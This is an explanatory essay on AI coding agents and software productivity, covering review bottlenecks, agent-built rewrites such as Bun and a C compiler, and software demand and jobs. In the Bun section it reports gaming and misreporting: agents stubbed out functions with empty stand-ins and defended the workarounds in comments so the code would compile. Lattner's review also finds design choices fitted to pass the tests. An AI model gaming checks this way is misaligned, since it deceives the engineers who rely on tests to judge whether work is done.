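Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the Jira tasks each company resolved, which happens once the code is in use, and the "epics" (whole features or projects) it completed. Both rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Given these data, a gain of more than 12% would be very surprising.

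The two studies' results are closer than they look. On GitHub, a 65% rise in pull requests from interactive agents went with a 20% rise in releases, a little under a third as much. At that ratio, the companies' 23% increase would mean about 7% more finished work, which is within Chen and Stratton's bound. Their result is better read as a small gain that they couldn't measure precisely than as no gain.

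Counting tasks avoids the trouble with release schedules, but if engineers with agents took on bigger tasks, the count would not show it. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average predicted length did not change after adoption. This check does not measure how well engineers did the tasks. If two engineers each resolve a ticket for a password-reset page, and only one tests it against a forged web address, each ticket still counts as one task.

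They found no measurable change in employment either. They counted the companies' total staff from LinkedIn profiles and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% due to agents. They counted engineers as active users in Jellyfish's data and can only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%, so a company with 100 engineers could have lost ten because of agents without the study detecting it.

If these companies had about the same number of people and completed only slightly more work, the time that agents saved on coding must have gone elsewhere. When Jellyfish presented an earlier version of the study, which covered 500 companies, it suggested that engineers may have used the time for extra testing, more thorough reviews and overdue cleanup, which are valuable but don't count as new features. It also suggested that companies may have used AI for low-risk work such as old bugs. In separate research,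 Jellyfish had found that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average, and it thought some of the extra code might be better tests and documentation.

AI coding tools do not seem to have moved engineers from coding to planning and design, as many people had hoped they would. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton examined 17 million Jira tasks. Before companies adopted Copilot or Cursor, 54% of their engineers' tasks were mostly coding and needed little knowledge of the company. After adoption, that share rose by one percentage point. The extra capacity seems to have gone into writing more code, which people then had to review. The study was done before companies made much use of autonomous agents.

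### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between agents' output and released software mainly to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of pull requests needed revisions. They argue that reviewers had more changes to review and more trouble with each one.

Review work is the number of pull requests times the average number of readings each one gets. Suppose a team used to get 100 pull requests a month and sent 20 of them back once, so its reviewers did 120 readings. If it now gets 123 and sends 30% of them back once, its reviewers do about 160 readings, a third more work from 23% more pull requests. The return rates are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the study.

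In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. The company gave its engineers AI tools without usage limits, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company came close to that goal in April 2026, by which time it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

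By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered a larger share of changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not reverse more changes than before or fix more of them after merging, which suggests that lighter human review did little harm in the short run. But colleagues also learn what is in a program through review. If Naur was right that programs depend on a team that understands them, the damage from skipping review would take more than a few months to appear.

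The developers did not hit the target simply by working longer or splitting up their work. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise, and the added pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more features and bug fixes. The gain was mostly in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones, which fits METR's finding that AI helped less in old, large projects. The researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable case and its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. They measured pull requests rather than what customers received.

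*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) uses Little's law, a rule from operations research, to explain the delays such queues cause. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, a company whose service builds and tests code automatically. Under Little's law, the average time a piece of work takes in a stable system equals the number of pieces in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes ten a week takes two weeks on average to finish each one. If agents let it have 40 in progress but it still finishes ten a week, the average rises to four weeks. Developers are busier and customers wait longer for each change.

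### Why comparisons between companies give larger gains

Jellyfish compared its own customers and found that heavy adopters of AI merge about twice as many pull requests as companies that use it less. Chen and Stratton, using Jellyfish's data, found a gain of 23%. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things.

In a hypothetical example, engineers at one company each merge 18 pull requests a month, and engineers at another merge 10. The first company adopts agents enthusiastically and rises to 22. The second hardly uses them and rises to 11 for unrelated reasons, such as a new testing system. The heavy user now merges twice as much per engineer, but it grew by 22% and the other company by 10%, so agents can be credited with only about 12 percentage points of its growth.

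Early adopters of AI tools are often more productive to begin with. At the company that He and colleagues studied, they had outperformed their coworkers by nearly two standard deviations before they used any AI tool. The estimated gain also depends heavily on the method. Pull requests per engineer at the company nearly doubled, but when He and colleagues compared each developer with that person's own past and allowed for changes affecting everyone in the same month, they could link AI to a rise of about 50%.

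Designs based on the timing of adoption can also understate the gain, because they average the heaviest users with people who have a licence and don't use it. At He's company, pull requests rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and went on rising with use, so an estimate made soon after adoption misses much of the effect. The comparison group also improves if engineers at companies that have not yet adopted a tool use AI on their private accounts. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their comparison group from a year earlier, but their estimate may then include the effects of anything else that changed on GitHub during that year.

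The doubling is therefore a poor guide to what an average company would gain by buying the tools, and Chen and Stratton's 23% doesn't reliably indicate what a company could gain if nearly everyone used agents for most of their work. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which covers 670 companies, reports that the leading teams run far more of their work through agents, but even it says that faster coding is not leading to faster delivery.

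### What the DORA surveys add

DORA (2025), a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals every year about how quickly their teams deliver changes (throughput) and how often those changes cause trouble (instability). In 2024, respondents' use of AI was associated with lower throughput. In 2025, when DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people, it was associated with higher throughput. AI use was still associated with more instability, which the report concluded AI "fails to fix" (quoted in RedMonk, 2025).

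The rise in throughput looks more encouraging than Chen and Stratton's result, but the two are compatible. Throughput rises when a team releases a faulty change and then a repair, even though customers get nothing more. DORA's figures also rely on people's reports about themselves and their teams, and METR's first trial showed how wrong developers can be about AI's effect on their own speed. The shift from 2024 to 2025 is still informative if people's errors were similar in both years. It fits the arrival in early 2025 of interactive agents, which Demirer and colleagues found helped at later stages than autocomplete did.

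The newest report, DORA (2026), offers a framework for calculating the financial return on AI coding tools. It is based largely on the 2025 survey and doesn't settle whether the gain has reached customers since. According to InfoQ (2026), the report presents its calculations as a "high-uncertainty estimate". It also counts the cost of checking AI output, which it calls a "verification tax", as a main part of the true expense now that running the models has become so much cheaper. Google Cloud, which published the report, tells companies to expect a temporary fall in productivity while they learn, and says that testing and change approval often become bottlenecks unless companies expand them.

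### Since the spring of 2026

Both main studies use data that are already somewhat dated. Demirer and colleagues measured developers who adopted agents in 2025, up to late December, and their app-store figures stop in May 2026. Chen and Stratton's data end in March. The share of GitHub pull requests that agents drafted more than doubled between March and September.

Relying on public GitHub data seems to be a smaller problem. Demirer and colleagues checked their list against Microsoft's internal records for November 2025. They had identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, but their data captured 73% of those people's use of it. The companies Chen and Stratton studied work mostly on private code and show the same shrinking gain.

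Evidence from later in 2026 comes mainly from companies that sell tools to developers. In February, Powell and Schmitt's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reported for CircleCI that average throughput across its customers' projects had risen by 59%, but that almost all of the rise was at the top teams. CircleCI's next figures, from 22 million automated runs in August, show that builds of the main program fail less often than at the start of the year and that developers repair them faster. But work on separate branches had grown by 40% since the first quarter, compared with 17% for the main program. The median project updated its main program about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter. The top 5% updated theirs more than ten times as often, and their lead had widened.

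CircleCI sells a service meant to relieve this bottleneck, and its customers aren't a random sample. Still, its figures match the two academic studies on the main point, that finished work is growing more slowly than started work, and they come from months when the tools were much better. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October JetBrains survey in which teams also report pressure on reviews.

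Developers seem to feel less benefit from AI than they did. In Atlassian's yearly survey, the share who say AI saves them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% said their work involved noticeably less friction than before AI. Developers may have stopped comparing their work with how they did it before AI, or they may now spend the saved hours checking what agents produce. Worse tools are an unlikely explanation, since the tools improved quickly that year.

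How much of the gap will close on its own depends on why the gains have been growing, and the evidence conflicts. Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their gain was stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that better models matter more than practice. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues at their company found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use and did not clearly jump after any of three model releases. But the study's records didn't include which model each developer was using, so it could have missed a jump.

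If practice matters most, companies that adopted agents late should be catching up with early adopters by now. CircleCI reports a widening gap between the top teams and the median, which is a reason to doubt that they are. If models matter most, everyone with a subscription gets the improvement at once, and companies differ in how quickly they can review and release what the models write.

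## Whether AI can also take on requirements, architecture and testing

If coding was never the main cost of software, that limits what AI can save only as long as people do the rest of the work. In Demirer and colleagues' model, that limit also rises whenever AI takes over a later stage. During 2026, several engineers gave agents whole programs to write, and three of them described in detail what the agents did and what people still had to do.

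*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a test of the model Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar move for the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent, and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) compares that project with other recent rewrites.

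| | C compiler | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 new lines of Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 of Rust | over 800,000 lines of Rust, replacing TypeScript |
| Time | two weeks | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Supervision | one researcher, mainly designing tests | one engineer, watching the agents and reading part of the code | one engineer, with teammates who reviewed the work |
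| Check on the result | existing compiler tests and comparison with GCC | Bun's own test suite | the old program, automated tests and human review |

In all three projects, the AI cost works out at roughly 15 to 21 cents per line of finished Rust.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini wanted a compiler that could build the Linux kernel and depended only on Rust's standard library. He fixed a few points of the design and left the rest to 16 agents. Each agent ran in an endless loop, and every new session started with no memory of the previous ones. To claim a task, such as parsing `if` statements, an agent added a file named after it so that no other agent would start the same one. When it finished, it merged the others' changes with its own and deleted the file. No agent managed the others, and each usually picked whatever looked like the next obvious problem.

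Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. Agents work to pass the tests they are given, so a faulty test leads them to solve the wrong problem. Carlini gathered existing compiler test suites, watched for mistakes the agents made, and wrote new tests to catch them. He also had the test program print only a few lines at a time, to avoid filling the model's input with useless text. Because agents would spend hours running tests, he let them run a random 1% or 10% of them.

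This worked well as long as there were hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different failure. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A script randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the script gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again. Halving the set each time would find one bad file among 100 in about seven tries. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

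The finished compiler builds a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler suites. But the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with optimisation turned off. It also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that step exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking old ones. Carlini tried hard to remove these limitations and only partly succeeded, so he judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

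Those are the limits of a model from February 2026. Its predecessor, released in November 2025, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real project. Much stronger models have appeared since.

### Lattner's review of the design

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and the C compiler Clang, read the compiler's code and its history for *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. The basic structure was there from the first major commit, and the agents kept its parts working together as the program grew, which he considered real progress.

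Lattner also found design choices that seemed meant to pass the tests rather than to work for C in general. A compiler built that way might handle the particular library files its tests use but have trouble with others. He expected the compiler to do badly outside its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs supported this.

Lattner saw nothing new in the design and thought the choice of subject explained part of the success. Compilers have well-documented designs and a clear standard of correctness, and the model's training data evidently included code from GCC and LLVM. The agents had no internet access while they worked, but some readers found passages that closely resembled existing code. On inventing new abstractions, Lattner wrote that "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist". The project is therefore better evidence that AI can rebuild a well-understood kind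 of system than that it can design an unfamiliar one.

### Bun in eleven days

Bun was written in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and it kept crashing or leaking memory because they had released it too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that rewriting it in Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime. Programmers have long distrusted rewrites. Engineer's Codex quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who in 2000 called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make.

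Sumner decided to translate the program file by file and keep its architecture, so that his team would still recognise it. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At the peak, 64 agents were producing about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used to decide what to do next. Once the program compiled, they used the failing tests in the same way. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

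The agents sometimes cheated when asked to get everything to compile, replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and adding long comments to defend the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Before merging the new version, he checked by hand that the tests were running.

The test suite made more than 1.38 million checks on a single platform, over two for every line of the original program. Sumner still counted 19 regressions, or things that used to work and now didn't. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, code inside Zig's `assert` always runs, while code inside Rust's `debug_assert!` runs during developers' testing but is left out of the version users get. The agents translated an `assert` containing necessary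 code into a `debug_assert!`, so a feature that refreshes a web page after each edit worked for developers but broke for some users. An agent had also left a temporary value of 64 in place of 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects had.

The team has fixed all 19, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. After 2,000 builds of a sample project, the new version used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old one. Claude Code has run on the new Bun since June, and barely anyone noticed. Sumner has an interest in the story, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

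If three engineers would have needed about 690 working days between them and one needed 11, the saving is more than sixtyfold. By Amdahl's formula, agents must have taken over about 98% of the labour, although coding is usually well under half of it. The share is so high because a port contains almost none of what Brooks called essential work. Sumner and his colleagues had spent five years deciding what Bun should do, and the Zig code and tests already contained those decisions. The true saving is smaller than sixtyfold, because that figure leaves out later repairs and 11 rounds of security review.

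### Moving the Copilot runtime one part at a time

Toub moved more gradually, replacing one component per pull request while colleagues kept adding features to the same program. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the move took 128 pull requests. Engineer's Codex counts 135 releases along the way, or about nine a week, so users were using each new part soon after the agents wrote it. A mistake in one component would affect only that component, and the team could tell where to look.

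GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that teammates also reviewed the code and built the connections that other programs use. No person read all 800,000 lines. Toub put his own time at about three weeks and estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two before agents existed. The summary by Engineer's Codex includes no figure from him for his colleagues' hours, so the total labour saved is uncertain. In GitHub's own measurements, the new runtime is 3 to 21 times as fast as the old one, depending on how other programs connect to it.

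### An old program as the specification

In all three projects, the agents' work could be checked against an external standard. Carlini had GCC and the compiler test suites, while Sumner and Toub had a working program to imitate. Engineer's Codex argues that agents suit rewrites because the existing application acts as the specification, but adds that they tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour.

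*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) gives examples of what a rewrite has to preserve. When Mark Downie moved the blogging program DasBlog to a newer version of Microsoft's web software, old web addresses still had to work and people had to be able to log in with their existing passwords. Someone who compared only the pages displayed by the old and new programs could miss a failure in either. If the online shop moved its password-reset page to another language, the equal delay could also disappear unnoticed.

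Some sceptics think the size of these projects encourages false hopes. A Microsoft job advertisement set a target of a million lines of code per engineer per month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a program of several million lines in months. Sumner has since beaten the advertised pace, at nearly 49,000 lines a day. But Bun had a very thorough test suite and its original author in charge. Van Deursen worries about board members in government and finance, whose old systems may have neither.

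### When nobody reads the code

StrongDM, a company that makes security software, went further than Sumner or Toub. Its chief technology officer set out the rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) that people must not write or review code. Willison (2026) notes that Dan Shapiro calls this level the "dark factory" in his scale of AI adoption, after factories where robots work with the lights off.

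At StrongDM, people define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. Agents write the code, test it on those scenarios using imitations of outside services such as Slack, and revise it until it passes. With an imitation email provider, a shop could likewise test thousands of requests to its password-reset page without emailing any customers.

The method is expensive. McCarthy's rule of thumb is that a company spending less than $1,000 a day on AI per engineer (about $250,000 a year) has room for improvement. Sumner spent about $15,000 a day, though only for 11 days.

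Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM, which sells security infrastructure, has come to treat human review as an obstacle instead of a safeguard, and that existing regulation isn't ready for software whose behaviour nobody has examined. If a fault lets an attacker in and the customer asks who approved the code, StrongDM would have to admit that nobody read it. It could answer that people approved the scenarios, but that is a good defence only if the scenarios covered the attack.

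*Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a similar factory at a much smaller company, Twill, a hiring marketplace that had outgrown the tools it started with. Agents now write most of Twill's code, and automated checks determine which changes join the main program. *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026) reports that merged pull requests rose 24-fold in six months. New features fell from 66% to 16% of merged pull requests, while what Cate calls guardrails, such as tests and automatic checks, rose from 12% to 36%.

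If Twill had merged 100 pull requests in the first month and 2,400 in the last, those shares would mean that features rose from 66 to 384, nearly sixfold, and guardrails from 12 to 864, or 72-fold. The starting month was probably a slow one, since Twill's one full-time engineer had only just finished repairing the old system. The split also depends on the sorting method, and a simpler one put the final share of guardrails at 22%. Even so, most of the extra output went into things other than features. Cate explains that Twill's only two engineers are the bottleneck on feature work, whereas guardrail work is more mechanical and agents can do far more of it.

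### Requirements

Even at StrongDM, people still specified what the software should do. Twill also began writing more detailed specifications, and by September its features were fewer and bigger, including a referral programme and a browser extension. Sumner and Toub needed little of this work because their old programs had already settled the requirements. By contrast, according to Engineer's Codex, building a new product raises questions such as how an interface should feel and whether some part of it needs to exist, which teams often answer by trial and error.

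AI already helps with some of this work. A current model asked for a password-reset page may well apply OWASP's published rules without being told to, so the shop's manager doesn't have to know them. Agents also make trial and error faster. The engineer behind Engineer's Codex, who works on a widely used agent, describes a backlog of ideas that had never been worth the time to try. A week of experiments turned up a few that clearly improved the agent's quality and speed.

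Choosing among the results is harder to hand over to AI. A model can give a link on a shop's website a sensible expiry time, but the shop has to deal with the complaints if customers find ten minutes too short. For standard features, AI can probably do most of the requirements work already, with a person approving its choices. For a new product, most of the work is finding out what particular people want and deciding whose wishes count, and even a better model would still have to get that information from them.

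### Architecture

Agents can set up a standard architecture and reorganise an existing one. Sumner wanted to divide Bun's code into about 100 separately compiled parts, which meant removing cases where two parts depended on each other. Agents worked out where the code causing these dependencies should go, wrote the plan down and carried it out. But Sumner chose the division, and the rest of Bun's architecture came from the Zig version.

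There is weaker evidence that agents keep a program easy to change. Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicate code, because models often write a function that already exists, and had another criticise the overall design. New features still often broke old ones. In a well-divided program, a change to one part seldom affects the others, so the breakage suggests weaknesses in the architecture as well as in the tests. Carlini responded by adding an automatic check that stopped new commits from breaking existing code, which protects features that have tests but doesn't make the next change easier to write.

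*Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes the same risk in older programs. Over the years a program comes to depend on things outside its code, such as other teams' expectations and half-forgotten services. Osmani, who likes working with agents, warns that unsupervised agents working on such programs may produce code that runs but has "the wrong system design and brittle tests". Osmani also mentions a view Naur would have shared, that any code an agent writes is old code from the start because the team didn't make the decisions in it.

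Agents can also make programs simpler when the job is narrow enough. Large companies use switches called feature flags to turn new features on for some users and off for others. Once a company decides whether to keep a feature, the flag and the unused code behind it are clutter. According to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026), Uber's system has removed more than 16,000 such flags and over a million lines of code, roughly 60 lines per flag. It combines agents with an older tool that edits code by fixed rules. Correctness is easy to define here too, since the program should behave exactly as it did before.

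AI can take over much of the architecture of familiar kinds of programs, and most of the labour of restructuring. Whether it can keep a large program in good order for years is unknown, because few large programs written mainly by agents are much more than a year old. Lattner expects good design to matter more as code gets cheaper to produce, because AI makes badly structured programs become confusing faster. His company makes tools for programmers, so it gains if he is right, but Carlini's difficulties also support his view.

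### Testing

Agents write many tests. At Twill, the share of feature pull requests that came with their own tests rose from 62% in April to 89% in September. That doesn't show how many faults the tests would catch, particularly when one agent writes both the code and its tests.

Planting faults in a program on purpose shows whether its tests would detect a change in the code. Suppose the reset page accepts a link if its age is at most ten minutes, written `age <= 10`. A tool changes this to `age < 10` and runs the tests again. Tests that try links aged five and twenty minutes pass on both versions, so they miss the fault. A test at exactly ten minutes fails on the altered version, so it detects the fault. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that plants such faults during rewrites. The add-on also runs the old and new programs on identical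 inputs and compares their answers, and it labels a result "not proven" if nothing ran or something differs. Planted faults can't show that the shop should have chosen an hour instead of ten minutes.

Even with a good test suite, a person has to interpret some of the failures. One of Bun's tests checked that reading a file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another caused an error, because the old version would run out of the memory set aside for the task. The Rust version needed less memory and could read the file, so the test failed because the program had improved. An agent that assumed the tests were always right might have restored the old limit.

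Agents can also search for faults that nobody wrote a test for. After the port, Sumner's team ran a program that continuously feeds strange inputs to Bun's file-reading code and passes any bug it finds to Claude to repair. About 100 billion runs had led to some 15 pull requests, all of which people reviewed.

Agents can now do most of the testing when they have a reference to compare against, such as GCC or an old program, provided that somebody makes sure they haven't emptied a function or skipped a test to get a passing result. Without a reference, they can only check that the code matches the specification, and Djinnlang's proofs have the same limit.

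### Review

Sumner relied on what he calls adversarial review. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others did nothing but look for faults in it. These reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In code that had compiled and looked plausible, one reviewer found a function that released memory another library was still using and would later release again, a mistake that can crash a program.

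A second reviewer, like a second program generated from the same request, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Giving the reviewers different information from the writer, as Sumner did, may reduce the mistakes they share but can't eliminate them. Most of his 19 regressions involved code that looked right in both languages, which suggests that this kind of review tends to miss such code.

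Elaborate review systems don't always do better than simple ones. A note in Osmani's newsletter describes how 13 engineers at the security company Teleport spent three months using AI models to look for weaknesses in the company's code. They built a system in which some agents searched and others argued over the findings, but it did worse than a plain prompt about a single file. Engineers at GitHub reported that better tools at first made their automatic reviewer worse, until they rebuilt its work around the evidence in the pull request. Teams therefore need to measure how well their AI reviewers find planted faults, much as they can with tests.

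Many engineers think that checks like these justify using code that nobody has read in full. In their view, a team gains confidence by fixing the process that produces the code instead of inspecting each line. Sumner fixed the process whenever agents misbehaved. Willison (2026) called the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Most people who use Bun have never read its code in any language, and they trust it because it works and because somebody is responsible for it.

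Ewerlöf insists that owners must understand their programs, which counts against this view, and Lattner requires his engineers to understand AI-written work as deeply as their own. The Bun team understands its program, although critics of this position can cite Bun, along with the Copilot runtime, as software that works without anyone having read all the code. Sumner read much of Bun's new code alongside the old, and he says that anyone who knows the Zig version can follow the Rust because the agents translated it so literally. Ewerlöf's argument applies more strongly to StrongDM's method, in which new code may have no author who understands it.

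At Uber, a separate AI check examines each removal of old code, and then the team that owns the code reviews it. This seems sensible for now. AI reviewers can do most of the line-by-line search for faults, which would relieve the queues that Chen and Stratton found after companies adopted agents. People still need to decide whether the change was a good idea and to know the program well enough to act when it fails. An AI reviewer with OWASP's guide has a good chance of noticing that the reset page accepts a forged web address. If it misses the mistake, somebody at the shop has to work out which customers received the attacker's link.

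## Software prices, demand and programmers' jobs

If agents keep taking over stages of the work, each program will need fewer hours from programmers. Whether there will then be fewer programmers also depends on how many more programs people want once programs cost less.

### Half the labour per program

Suppose a program that took 1,000 hours of programmers' time now takes 500, and its price halves too. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, halving the price multiplies the number of programs people buy by 2^ε. Each program takes half the work, so programmers' total hours change by a factor of

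0.5 × 2^ε

| Elasticity (ε) | Programs bought | Programmers' total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 0.71× |
| 1 | 2× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 2.83× | 1.41× |

A better tool makes the fall or rise in total hours larger. If the labour needed per unit of software and its price both fell to a tenth, total hours would shrink to 0.32 times the old level at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and grow to 3.2 times that level at 1.5.

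The calculation assumes that programmers' labour is the whole cost of software and that sellers pass on the whole saving. Real prices also have to cover sales, support and servers. If programmers' pay makes up half the price, halving the labour needed lowers the price by only a quarter, and the elasticity has to reach about 2.4 to keep total hours the same. If the seller keeps the saving as profit, the price stays the same and the hours halve, whatever the elasticity.

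Programmers also lose some of the spending on software to the cost of AI. Suppose a program used to cost $100 in wages and now costs $50 in wages and $10 in AI usage. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before and buy 1.67 times as many programs. Programmers used to receive all of that money, but now they receive about 83% and the AI company receives the other 17%.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it leaves out new or better products, which people may buy even if prices stay the same. It doesn't cover programs that need no human work either, and for those no elasticity is high enough to preserve a programmer's job.

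### Cotton, steel and cars

In *AI and Jobs* (2018), Bessen used the same relation to explain two centuries of American manufacturing. In his model, a 1% rise in output per worker changes employment by ε − 1 percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. During the 19th century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, enough to employ about three times as many workers.

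Employment of production workers in American woven cloth manufacturing then fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. In steel, it fell from over 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Imports explain part of the loss, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

His explanation is that people put cloth to uses of different value. They will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but they buy draperies only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, each price cut opens up many new uses. Once closets are full, a further cut adds little. Bessen's estimates of the elasticity fall accordingly:

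| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The model fits the data very closely, but a smooth curve will usually fit prices and quantities that moved in one direction for a century. All three industries also grew huge, and an industry whose customers lost interest early would have produced different figures.

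Bessen limits the argument to technology that does part of a job. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. He also limited his forecast to the 10 or 20 years after 2018, because after that markets might become saturated and AI might replace many more occupations entirely.

### How much more software people want

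Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, thinks demand for software is still far from saturated, more like demand for cotton in 1810 than in 1995. He counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. (His series runs higher than the Bureau of Labor Statistics count of 1.9 million developers and testers for 2023, so comparing the two figures doesn't show growth.) Adjusted for prices, output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output has grown by about 9.3% a year, so with output per developer growing at 6.0%, the number of developers has to rise by about 3% a year.

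The same data allow a rough guess at the elasticity, which Bessen doesn't estimate directly. Output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, or a little over 4% a year. If lower production costs explained all of the growth in output, the elasticity would be slightly above 2, and faster tools would create jobs. The true figure is probably lower, because smartphones, faster networks and cheap computing also increased demand for software.

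Correcting for errors in price statistics would lower the estimate further. The Productivity Institute's *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software* (2023) found that the usual methods consistently underestimate how far business software prices have fallen. Correcting the statistics would add the same amount to the growth of output and of output per developer. If prices fell three percentage points a year faster than the statistics show, the estimate would drop from just above 2 to about 1.7.

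Bessen finds it hard to see why a further 50% gain in productivity should eliminate jobs when a 150% gain did not. But the earlier gain took 22 years, which gave businesses time to think of new uses for software. If the next one takes two or three years, programmers could lose work before demand catches up, even if the long-run elasticity is high. Demand may also be nearly saturated in the phone app stores, where Demirer and colleagues found many more new apps but no increase in use. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) says cheaper production makes more applications worth building, but treats the size of the effect on total demand as an open empirical question.

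### Whether customers pay less or build their own

There is little direct evidence that customers are paying less for software because of AI. The best indirect evidence comes from *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies have begun to write programs they used to buy.

Customers choosing between buying software and building it compare the full cost of each option over the same period. The cost of buying includes the subscription, connecting and administering the product, and being locked in. The cost of building includes writing and checking the code, moving data, hosting and maintenance, plus the expected cost of failures. Agents have made writing the code much cheaper, but it is less clear how much they reduce the other costs. Customers should therefore first replace narrow tools such as screen recorders, where those other costs are small.

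US national accounts show no shift from packaged to in-house software so far. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of private software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But statisticians value in-house software by what its developers are paid, so the figure doesn't change if the same staff build twice as much with agents. The share of packaged software would also rise if vendors charged more without selling more.

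Surveys show more change. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the equivalent itself with coding agents. That could mean one small tool at a very large company. Of the 13,338 developers who described the software they build in-house in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors, while 77.3% were writing small scripts and 63.0% were writing internal tools for their team.

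Malo and colleagues also followed an extreme case, the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other commercial products. Its developers and their agents produced 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. According to the project's own plans, the typical application is 50% ready for real work. A company could hardly cancel its Photoshop licences for software in that state, but it might mention the project when negotiating its next contract. If customers get discounts by threatening to build their own software, prices could fall without anyone switching, and these data would not show it.

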